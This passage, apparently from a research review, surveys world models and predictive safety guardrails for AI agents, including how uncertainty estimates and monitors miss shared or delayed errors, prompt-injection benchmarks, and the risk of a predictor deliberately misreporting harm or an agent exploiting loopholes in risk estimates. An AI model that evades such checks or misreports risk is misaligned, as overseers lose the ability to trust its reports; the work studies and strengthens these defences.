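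The reason is that an instruction to set the third observed variable to 1 became an instruction to set the third latent variable to 1, but nothing in training made the two correspond. The network could still predict one step ahead for actions like those in its training data, because it had learned to translate its latent variables back into the right observations. Its errors grew when it had to simulate several steps after a new action. The wrapper, which set the observed variable instead, improved the network's score on the small systems from 0.68 to 0.34.

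But latent variables aren't always a handicap. During training, a penalty encouraged the model to keep few connections between variables, which helps only if the variables are the right ones. Without this penalty, the latent model scored 0.35, even with no wrapper. It scored 0.20 when its training data also showed what a different action would have done at each step. That was the best result for any model on the small systems with actions that set one variable, although Madapathi didn't run this version on the larger systems.

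### The withdrawn 36-fold claim

An earlier version of the study reported a violation rate of 0.5% for Madapathi's model, compared with 18% for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi later reran the experiments and withdrew the claim.

The original model had learned that no variable affected any other. The test did not reveal this because each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a model could pass by predicting that a variable set to 2 would be about 2, without predicting any indirect effect.

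The Transformer had failed for an unrelated reason. The unsafe values in the test ran from 1.6 to 2.5, but the training data included only values between −1.5 and 1.5. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

### How choosing creates optimism

Suppose a planner has ten equally harmful actions to choose from. Its world model predicts the harm of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The planner chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm.

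Each prediction has a 6.7% chance of being at least 1.5 units too low, so the chance that at least one of the ten is that low is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The planner always picks the action with the lowest prediction, so about half the time its choice looks at least 1.5 units safer than it is. The average error of the chosen prediction is also about 1.5 units. With 100 actions, the average error rises to about 2.5 units, even though each prediction is as accurate as before.

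The same effect makes deferring less reliable. If every action is two units above the safety limit, the planner should defer. Each action has a 2.3% chance of looking safe, but the chance that at least one looks safe is about 21% with ten actions and 90% with 100.

A biased forecast is a different problem, because a model that underestimates every action's harm by 1.5 units does so whether or not anyone uses its predictions. Engineers can discover the bias by testing the model on randomly chosen actions, and correct it by adding 1.5 to each prediction. In the example with ten actions, the same test would show an average error of zero, because the error appears only in the actions that the planner selects. No single correction would remove that error, since its size depends on how many actions the planner compares. A planner can have both problems if it relies on a robot model that tends to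 show actions succeeding when they would fail.

In practice, some actions are safer than others, so choosing by the forecast still helps. Suppose the true harm of the ten actions varies as much as the errors do. The chosen action then looks about 2.2 units safer than average but is only about 1.1 units safer. Halving its apparent advantage would correct the estimate, and is the same as applying Kahneman and Tversky's formula with *c* set to 0.5. The overestimate is also smaller when the actions resemble each other, because the model tends to make similar errors about all of them.

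The same argument applies to human forecasters. A homeowner who collects ten quotes for a repair and accepts the lowest will often pick the builder who most underestimated the work. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. People and machines that choose by comparing noisy forecasts therefore err in the same direction and for the same reason. The error may often be larger in machines, because a planner can compare thousands of actions while a person usually considers a few. With 1,000 equally harmful actions, the average error of the chosen prediction would be about 3.2 units.

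### Limits on planning with an imperfect model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the real environment would reverse the order. The paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable if the planner can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as all those that pick actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

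The proof doesn't show that the reversals are large. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a serious reversal becomes possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let *δ* be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, and let *ε* be the largest reversal, in total reward, that the designer will accept. The safe horizon is:

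*H* = ½ × [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

If the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point and the designer accepts a reversal of 1, *H* is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends *H* only to 101 steps. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a planner that looks further ahead won't necessarily go wrong.

Tests of real planners give mixed results. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a four-legged robot to walk inside a learned model. With little or no protection against exploitation, the robot earned high rewards in its imagined rollouts, but outside the model it collided with things or couldn't walk at all. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step kept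 the errors small.

A planner can also overestimate its reward without exploiting its model's mistakes. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that searched for actions in different ways. With a horizon of 10 steps, all of them overestimated their future reward by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19. Much of this error was probably ordinary bias, because the planners relied on an estimate of long-term reward that training had deliberately pushed upwards. If the planner that followed the model's gradients had been better at finding the model's mistakes, it should have overestimated by clearly more than the planners that tried random variations, but it didn't. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) cites work by Sims and colleagues in which cutting rollouts short led to overestimated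 rewards even when the model was exact.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A common defence is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data, starting each from different random settings. Their predictions should be similar where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so disagreement is a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned such a warning into a penalty for agents that learn only from recorded data:

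penalized reward = predicted reward − *λ* × uncertainty

Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while another has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. The first action scores higher if *λ* is 0.5 (8 to 7.5), but the second scores higher if *λ* is 1 (7 to 6).

Yu and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the model's true error and *λ* is large enough, the penalized total can't exceed the total reward the agent actually receives. Uncertainty estimates used in practice aren't guaranteed to be that large, including theirs, which was the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicted for its own forecast. Even so, their method did better on average than a similar method without the penalty in 11 of 12 simulated tests.

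The penalty can prevent a bad choice only if the model is more uncertain about some actions than others. In the example with ten equally harmful actions, every prediction is equally uncertain, so the penalty lowers every score by the same amount and the planner makes the same choice. It would at least be less confident, and might defer.

Li and colleagues applied the method to their four-legged robot in 2025, using the disagreement between five predictors as the uncertainty. With *λ* at 0.5 or below, the robot exploited the model's errors. With *λ* at 2 or above, it mostly stood still, because leaving familiar states brought a penalty. A value of 1 worked best. They also trained a walking policy from recordings of a real robot, without a physics simulator, and ran it successfully on the robot.

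*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested how well the disagreement in Li's released model matched its errors. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, where 1 is perfect, but it greatly understated their size. If its scale had been accurate, about 68% of the true values would have fallen within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did after 100 steps.

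This was partly because the program averaged the five predictions at each step and started all five predictors from that average at the next, so their disagreements couldn't build up as the errors did. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecast, the share rose to 33%. The five predictors also have most of one network in common, which limits how much they can disagree.

If an uncertainty estimate is always too small by the same factor, a designer can compensate by raising *λ*. Here the factor grew with the length of the rollout, so no single value of *λ* would be right for every step. The underestimate matters more for a check with a fixed safety limit, because that check depends on how large the error could be. Singh measured one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so it remains unclear how much the underestimate affects the robot's behaviour.

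Other recent methods handle uncertainty differently. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) drops the penalty and trains the agent on a range of models that are all plausible given the data, which is meant to avoid the excessive caution that left Li's robot standing still. *RENEW* (2026) asks people to compare predictions and uses their answers to repair the model. People easily spot gross physical errors of the kind planners exploit, but the method chooses which predictions to show them based on the model's uncertainty, so it could miss errors where that uncertainty is low.

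### Cost limits and filters for unfamiliar states

An uncertainty penalty doesn't distinguish between harmful and harmless surprises. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate cost for harm, such as 1 for each collision, and trains the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost below a limit. A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight whenever the cost exceeds the limit.

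SafeDreamer applies cost limits inside a world model, so the agent can learn from imagined collisions. Wang and colleagues list it as a representative defence at the planning stage. *SafeDojo* (2026) does something similar for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It uses a video model to predict what will happen, then estimates progress from the predicted images and collision risk from the model's latent variables.

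Such limits stop an agent from trading safety for reward, but they can't prevent an accident that the model doesn't predict. A limit on average harm also allows occasional serious accidents.

A safety filter lets an ordinary controller run the robot until the predicted outcome looks unsafe, then replaces the controller's action with a safer one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) introduced UNISafe, a filter that also treats unfamiliar predicted states as unsafe. It measures unfamiliarity by how much the predictions of an ensemble of models disagree, and steers the robot back towards situations covered by the models' training data.

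### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's prediction is the truth plus a shared error *b* and an individual error *e*. Subtracting one prediction from another cancels the truth and *b*, leaving only the difference between the individual errors. The models can therefore agree almost perfectly and all be wrong by *b*. Adding more models doesn't help, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that averaging any number of their answers leaves *b* unchanged.

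Cao and Bansal showed this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie* (2026). They trained a world model on 1,500 drives over normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. If the car normally covers 2 metres per step, it covers 3 in the slippery zone, but five models might predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres there. These predictions differ by at most 20 centimetres, but all are about a metre short.

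UNISafe used an ensemble of this kind. The disagreement between its models was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside, and it stayed below the warning level until the car hit an obstacle. Bengio's remedy, to rely on the most cautious plausible theory, would also have failed here, because it requires at least one theory to be right and none of these models was trained on examples of slipping.

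The disagreement can even shrink as the predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started rollouts from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. The five predictors disagreed strongly at first. Within the 50-step rollout, their disagreement fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. The rollouts seemed to move towards states that were common in the training data, where the predictors agreed. The predicted rewards were also too high, possibly because the common states came from successful behaviour. If so, this resembles the error of a robot model that shows a dropped object arriving on its shelf.

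Singh's high rank correlation may hold only near the training data, though a safety check's warning matters most for unfamiliar actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well for behaviour like that in the training data, with a correlation of 0.678, but hardly at all for random behaviour, at 0.027.

Separately developed models can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. If three forecasters' errors are equal in size and correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 53% at 0.2, a typical correlation for people. For these three models, checking a forecast with a second model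 was therefore a much weaker safeguard than checking it with a second person. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may differ.

Cao and Bansal's remedy is a filter that measures, at each step, the difference between the state the model predicted and the state it infers from the latest camera image. The larger the recent differences, the wider the range of possible next states the filter considers, and it judges the action by the most dangerous state in that range. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered away from the obstacle in time. A driver who has never driven on ice might at first brake too late for the same reason as the ensemble, then recover as the filter did, by noticing that the car is moving further than expected.

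They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that tossed a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images reached the model late, the filter rescued twice as many of the throws that would otherwise have missed as the best rival filter did. In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had fewer failures than Cao and Bansal's filter when conditions changed, but the robot often stalled before finishing the task.

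This kind of filter needs a visible error before the harm occurs. The car had several steps on the slippery ground before it reached the obstacle. If the first wrong prediction causes the accident, the filter has no earlier error to respond to.

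## Software guardrails that predict an agent's effects

Cao and Bansal's filter works because a slipping car shows an error before it hits anything. Software often shows no error before it causes harm. A command can do exactly what the agent intended and still cause harm weeks later in a program the agent never opened.

Several guardrails try to predict the effects of an agent's action before the agent takes it. They often make agents follow written safety rules more closely, but researchers have barely tested whether the guardrails can predict delayed harm.

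### A valid change that breaks something else

Suppose an online shop stores payments in a database table with a uniqueness constraint, which prevents two rows from having the same payment reference. The shop asks an agent to import old records, some of which share a reference. The database rejects them, so the agent removes the constraint. The command is valid, the agent has permission to run it, and the import succeeds.

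A separate billing service relied on that constraint. When a payment request times out, the service retries it. The service records each payment before charging the card, so the database used to reject the duplicate record and prevent a second charge. Without the constraint, the database accepts both records and the customer pays twice.

If the service repeats one payment in 1,000 and the shop takes 2,000 a day, about two customers a day pay twice. A trial run of 100 payments would probably not reveal the problem, because there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of them would be repeated.

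The billing service doesn't appear in the command. To predict the harm, a guardrail would need access to the billing code or information about the effects of similar changes elsewhere. It would also have to predict effects that occur after the agent's task ends.

### How SafePred turns a prediction into advice

*SafePred*, from February 2026, describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its motivating example, which resembles the database change, an agent needs a different version of Python to run a project, so it changes the version the operating system uses. The project runs, but package managers and important services break, and the user may have to reinstall the system.

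SafePred's world model is a large language model with a detailed prompt. For each action the agent proposes, the model receives the user's task, the agent's current plan, its last seven steps, a text description of the screen and a set of safety policies. It then predicts how the screen will change in the short term and how the action will affect the task in the long term, such as by advancing it, stalling it or creating an irreversible obstacle. SafePred doesn't use a step-by-step rollout for the long-term prediction, because its designers consider rollouts unreliable on screens that can change or contain attacks.

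The policies define what counts as a risk. A language model extracts them from safety documents and merges duplicates, and SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. The world model lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.

If the score is no higher than a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail blocks it and gives the agent the policy the action would violate, the predicted result and an alternative to try. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts. Madapathi's planner, by contrast, deferred when every candidate failed. In one of SafePred's tests, an agent was about to enter the placeholder "password" when a command prompted for an administrator's password. The guardrail predicted that the password could end up exposed in logs or scripts,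 and the agent waited for a person to type it.

The rule about serving the task is a poor guide to delayed harm, since removing the constraint does serve the import. The prompt also covers irreversible changes, data loss and configuration changes, which might catch the problem. But the billing service won't appear in the input unless the agent happens to have looked at it recently.

### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

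OS-Harm is a set of desktop tasks in which an agent may encounter a malicious instruction or make a harmful mistake on its own. WASP tests agents on websites where an attacker has planted instructions. The table shows the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the safety policies and the share it completed. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, followed policies | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, followed policies | WASP, completed |
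|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety warning | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Written policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Warnings and written policies made the agent safer, but it completed fewer tasks. SafePred improved both safety and task completion, probably because its feedback also steers the agent back to its task. These gains depend on a capable predictor. With one smaller open model as the predictor, the agent completed only 19% of OS-Harm tasks, fewer than with no guardrail. According to the paper, such models often misclassify reasonable exploration as dangerous.

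The researchers also had guardrails label individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps, compared with 5.2% for HarmonyGuard and 2.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another reactive guardrail. If these errors were independent, SafePred would raise at least one false alarm in about 60% of runs with 20 safe steps. A false alarm usually leads to a revision rather than a failed task, but the guarded agent took about three times as long as the unguarded one.

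Every WASP attack counts as a short-term risk, so the evidence on delayed harm comes from 44 OS-Harm tasks, such as changing file permissions or repairing code, that the researchers judged to carry long-term risks. The agent followed the policies in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. Switching off SafePred's long-term prediction reduced this to 41, which suggests that the prediction mattered, but the difference was only three tasks. When given a general safety warning, the agent also followed the policies in all 44 tasks but completed only one.

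The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35%, but that is the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. The agent completed 35 tasks overall, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones, which leaves 11 of 44, or 25%. The unguarded agent completed 10.

A language model judged whether the agent had followed the policies. The tasks don't model what happens afterwards, a limitation noted in the paper, so nobody observed whether a delayed harm occurred.

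### Newer guardrails and stricter tests

*DreamGuard* (August 2026) detects unsafe runs better than SafePred. It makes predictions with a small network instead of asking a large language model to write them out. The network keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts how the next action will change it. DreamGuard then uses the predicted summary to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up.

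| Test | Unsafe runs caught, SafePred | Unsafe runs caught, DreamGuard | False alarms, SafePred | False alarms, DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 37.0% | 96.3% | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 33.5% | 76.9% | 5.1% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 37.5% | 74.2% | 1.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 14.7% | 77.2% | 30.8% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard caught at least about twice as many unsafe runs as SafePred on every test, and each check took about 0.025 seconds, compared with at least 7 seconds for SafePred. But it raised far more false alarms on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. It did best on SafetyDrift, which also supplied its training data, though the test used separate runs.

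The training data marked each dangerous step and gave the steps shortly before it a partial danger score. DreamGuard therefore takes something like an outside view, based on how similar runs ended, while SafePred simulates the case at hand. Prediction still seems to help. When DreamGuard scored the current state instead of the predicted one, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4% and it caught slightly fewer unsafe runs. But the accuracy of an outside view depends on its records, and a recorded run that ended before any customer paid twice would count as safe.

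*SeerGuard* (2026) applies prediction to phone agents, screening the user's instruction first and then the likely consequences of each action.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, from November 2026, tests whether the predictions themselves cause the gains. The researchers added a compulsory check like SafePred's to four newer models. On digital office work, all four models' safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three completed less of their work. On simulated household tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 33.0% with confirmed safety, up from 20.4%, while the other three models' shares fell. With the check, the models had to process about six times as much text on the office work and about three times as much on the household tasks.

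The researchers then changed the feedback that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, received on the office work.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| True result of the proposed action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted predictions gave the highest safety score, probably because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that a guardrail predicts well. The robot model that predicted failure for almost every LIBERO-10 action looked cautious for a similar reason.

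The last row is the most relevant to delayed harm. The researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and reported its actual effects, but the agent was no safer than with ordinary predictions. The agent may have used the reports poorly, but even a perfect report on one step can omit harm that comes later. In the shop's case, the report would show only that the command had worked.

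### Projecting the effects of advice

A model that only gives advice can also cause delayed harm, through the people who follow it. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to project such effects across society. Given a question and a draft answer, a language model lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when only unlikely events remain. The program then selects the likeliest and most serious events, identifies the groups of people they would affect, and describes each group's probable concerns. The model that drafted the answer uses this feedback to revise it.

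To test foresight, Sun and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with the help of a language model. The prompts look harmless, but acting on an answer could hurt someone. The method was more than 20% better than other approaches at recognising them.

The evaluation also used three existing sets of prompts. GPT-4o judged the revised answers better than those from a method in which several models debate 92%, 76% and 54% of the time. However, the answers were written by an "uncensored" version of Vicuna, which left plenty of room for improvement, and many of the prompts were openly harmful, so recognising the harm took little foresight.

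None of these scores measures whether a prediction came true. GPT-4o's preferences show which answer it rated better. For the labels on the 100 prompts, a language model drafted possible long-term consequences, and human annotators checked whether they led to a plausible harm. A method that also writes chains of consequences could score well by producing similar ones, whether or not they would come true.

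A chain of events can be quite unlikely as a whole even if each event is plausible, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model this uncertainty. Of the errors they found in a sample of projections, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies.

Their one comparison with history uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They left out names and dates and asked the model how to write software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine to pass. The first answer gave instructions. The method then projected an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised against the plan. But the scandal was probably in the model's training data, so leaving out the names may not have disguised it. One success also doesn't show how often equally alarming projections would be wrong. A fairer test would use decisions that people made after the model's training ended,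 and count the predicted harms that never happened as well as those that did.

An accurate projection doesn't guarantee a better answer. Someone planning to rob a shop asked how long a cousin should wait in the car. The method identified the people the robbery would affect, but the revised answer still included the advice to wait "for the shortest possible time".

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

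A predictor with its own goals might misreport a risk on purpose. Language models could acquire such goals by imitating people, or from training that rewards answers people like. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the organisation he founded, propose a predictor called Scientist AI that avoids both influences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a formal argument for its safety.

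The training data would separate facts from claims. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use the example of Ptolemy in *The Scientist AI*. He wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The predictor would learn that he wrote this and have to infer from all the evidence whether he was right. Training would reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its predictions. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance.

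Used as a guardrail, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm if an agent acts and if it abstains. The guardrail compares the two using odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*):

excess risk = log(odds of harm if the agent acts) − log(odds of harm if it abstains)

The guardrail blocks an action if it increases the risk of harm, compared with not acting, by more than a set threshold. Suppose the risk of harm is 5% if the agent removes the database constraint and 1% if it leaves the constraint in place. Removing it multiplies the odds of harm by about 5.2, so a guardrail that allowed at most a threefold increase in the odds would block the change. Safety rules can also be ambiguous, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes estimating the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of a rule.

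The formal argument concerns harms that need planning. To help bring one about, a predictor would have to give many false reassurances that fit together. Few predictors would do so by chance, even among those that fit the data equally well, and consequence-invariant training has no direct reason to favour them. This leads to a bound:

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If the possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but it does not measure them.

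The argument also relies on separating facts from claims. The paper specifies what this separation must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. It assumes that the predictor can apply the distinction even in subjects where nearly all the evidence is people's claims.

The predictor might learn to make its forecasts come true, for example by predicting a bank run that the prediction then causes. To prevent this, LawZero proposes asking during training what would happen if the predictor gave various answers, without rewarding it for the real outcome of any of them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these hypothetical cases accurately remains an open problem. A network might also contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its output. The design is meant to prevent this by making the predictor reason through explicit statements that people can inspect, but the formal paper describes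 this as only a partial solution.

The argument addresses deception but not honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which is its most important limit for delayed harm. It also doesn't establish that the data reveal the relevant hazards. An honest predictor that had never seen the billing code could still rate the database change as safe. It might do better if its data covered many other removed constraints, because it could then estimate how often such changes break something without knowing how this one would. An agent that has learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate could also manipulate predictions deliberately.

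LawZero says Scientist AI will judge other systems' actions more accurately and honestly, and block harmful ones. LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of the complete system doing this, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as unfinished. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio believes a guardrail must be at least as smart as the system it guards. That would make a full version expensive to train. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses using the predictor to check a proposed software patch, argues that developers would still need independent verification and operational controls.

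The closest thing to a test is a 2024 simulation in which Bengio and colleagues tried the cautious rule they had proposed. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. The guardrail judged each action by the most cautious of the theories it considered. When it considered a wide range of theories, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With a narrow range, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With an intermediate range, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The simulation had only 1,024 candidate theories, and the true one was always among them, which could not be guaranteed for a guardrail on real software.

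### Effects that a predictor leaves out

People's imagined futures are often abbreviated and detached from context, and these guardrails seem likely to share both faults.

SafePred's long-term prediction is about the user's task and is based on one screen and the last seven steps, so it is likely to omit effects on other programs, other people's work and anything after the task ends. DreamGuard summarises the whole run, but learns only from harms that occurred within a recorded run.

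Sun's method projects effects years ahead for many groups of people, so it may make the opposite error and exaggerate the harm. It traces the consequences of the advice but can leave out other events, such as a manager noticing the problem and stopping it. This would resemble the football fans' focalism.

The cause may still differ from the human one. The football fans knew about their classes and friends and only needed the diary to remind them. A reminder wouldn't help a guardrail that never received the billing code, so developers would have to find the programs that use the table and add them to its input. If the guardrail had the code and still left the service out of its prediction, the error would be closer to the fans' error.

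*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* comes closest to measuring abbreviation. Seven models read recorded runs and predicted whether the current action, or a particular later one, would be unsafe. Several caught a much smaller share of unsafe actions when predicting beyond the first step, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. This can happen when most actions are safe. If 5% are unsafe, a model that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe ones. Some of the decline may reflect the difficulty of guessing what the agent would do next.

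That study counts only risks within the recorded runs, so a double charge the following week wouldn't count as a miss. No published study appears to have measured which kinds of effects these guardrails fail to predict.

Researchers could do this with pairs of software systems, much as the Flip Test uses pairs of images. A billing service would depend on the constraint in only one system. An agent would propose the same command in both, and the researchers would run each system for a simulated month to see what happened. If the guardrail rated the command equally risky in both, the researchers could show it the billing code or ask it to predict the whole month. The guardrail had lacked context if the code helped, and had predicted too short a period if the longer prediction helped.

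## Agents that can simulate but seldom do

A guardrail can't predict a double payment if it never receives the billing code. Even a perfect prediction won't prevent harm if the agent doesn't request it, misreads it or ignores it. In tests of models from 2025 and earlier, access to an exact simulator rarely helped and often hurt. Some newer models plan more safely when prompted to predict the result of each step, but the prompt must also include an instruction to look for hazards.

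Simulating every action isn't a good remedy, because most simulations take time without changing the decision.

### An exact copy of the environment

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models a simulator and recorded whether they used it. They tested four GPT models up to GPT-5, two Llama 4 models and three Qwen2.5-VL models, all from 2025 or earlier.

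In four action tasks, the models had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, navigate a building, move objects with a robot arm, or push boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the task's environment. An agent could try up to three moves in the copy and see pictures of the result before deciding what to do in the original. The copy made no prediction errors, so if agents failed to benefit, the cause had to be how they used it or the rules of the test.

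Four sets of questions tested spatial reasoning about pictures. A still picture has no environment to copy, so the simulator was a video generator, Wan2.1, whose predictions could be wrong.

Each model worked without the simulator, then with the option of using it, and then with instructions to use it before every action. The table shows the results for the action tasks.

| Model | Attempts that used the optional simulator | Success without it | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
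|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the optional simulator, and all nine did worse when they had to use it. According to the paper's summary, the largest fall was 5%, but Llama 4 Maverick's success rate fell by 8 percentage points even when the simulator was optional.

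The summary also reports that some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure comes from the question sets, where five models used it that rarely and GPT-5 never did. Ignoring it there was arguably sensible, since requiring models to use it didn't raise any model's average accuracy. The action tasks are better evidence that agents missed an opportunity by not using the simulator.

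### Running out of turns

Each attempt could last at most 15 turns, and a simulation seems to have used a turn, as a real move did. When required to simulate, GPT-5-mini averaged about 10 simulations in 13 turns, leaving only three or four turns for real moves. Without the simulator, it averaged seven turns, all real moves. The steep falls in the last column may therefore have occurred because agents ran out of turns, rather than because the simulations misled them.

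When simulation was compulsory, GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 91%. No other model improved there. GPT-5 had more turns than it needed, and even then it averaged fewer than two simulations per attempt. The lake is also a task where a single bad move can't be undone, because falling into a hole ends the attempt.

The instructions described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", which may have discouraged agents from trusting it. An agent that discounted the output of an exact copy was partly following its instructions.

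Chance also affects the results, since each model attempted each task only once under each condition. On one question set, GPT-5 got 6.9% of the questions right only when the simulator was available and 6.5% right only when it wasn't. It never used the simulator on these questions, so the simulator's predictions can't have caused either difference.

### Three ways to waste a correct prediction

Qian and colleagues compared attempts with and without the simulator and found three kinds of failure.

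Some agents simulated moves with obvious results, or sent the video generator requests so vague that the video could mean several things. They also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured. If that answer was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that seemed to confirm it. This resembles confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing answers and comparing the results.

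Others misread the answer, drawing the wrong conclusion from the pictures they received.

Agents also failed to act on what they had seen. Some kept replanning or repeated the same moves, while others became more confident in a mistaken belief even though the simulation contradicted it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, a 2025 paper, describes a related gap between identifying a risk and acting on it.

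The paper estimates that agents misused about 15% of predictions. This figure is rough because GPT-4o assigned the causes in most cases. GPT-4o's main explanation matched the researchers' own in 49 of 60 cases, but the researchers had used those same cases to draw up the categories.

Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign of unresolved confusion, but difficult tasks may have led agents both to simulate more and to fail more.

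### Results on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on the leading models of late 2026. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write plans for 100 cooking tasks. A program then carried out each plan in a simulated kitchen and checked for latent failures, which don't stop the plan but spoil the result later. Some are reversible, such as forgetting to salt a soup, but others are not, such as slicing raw chicken on a board and then using the unwashed board for salad.

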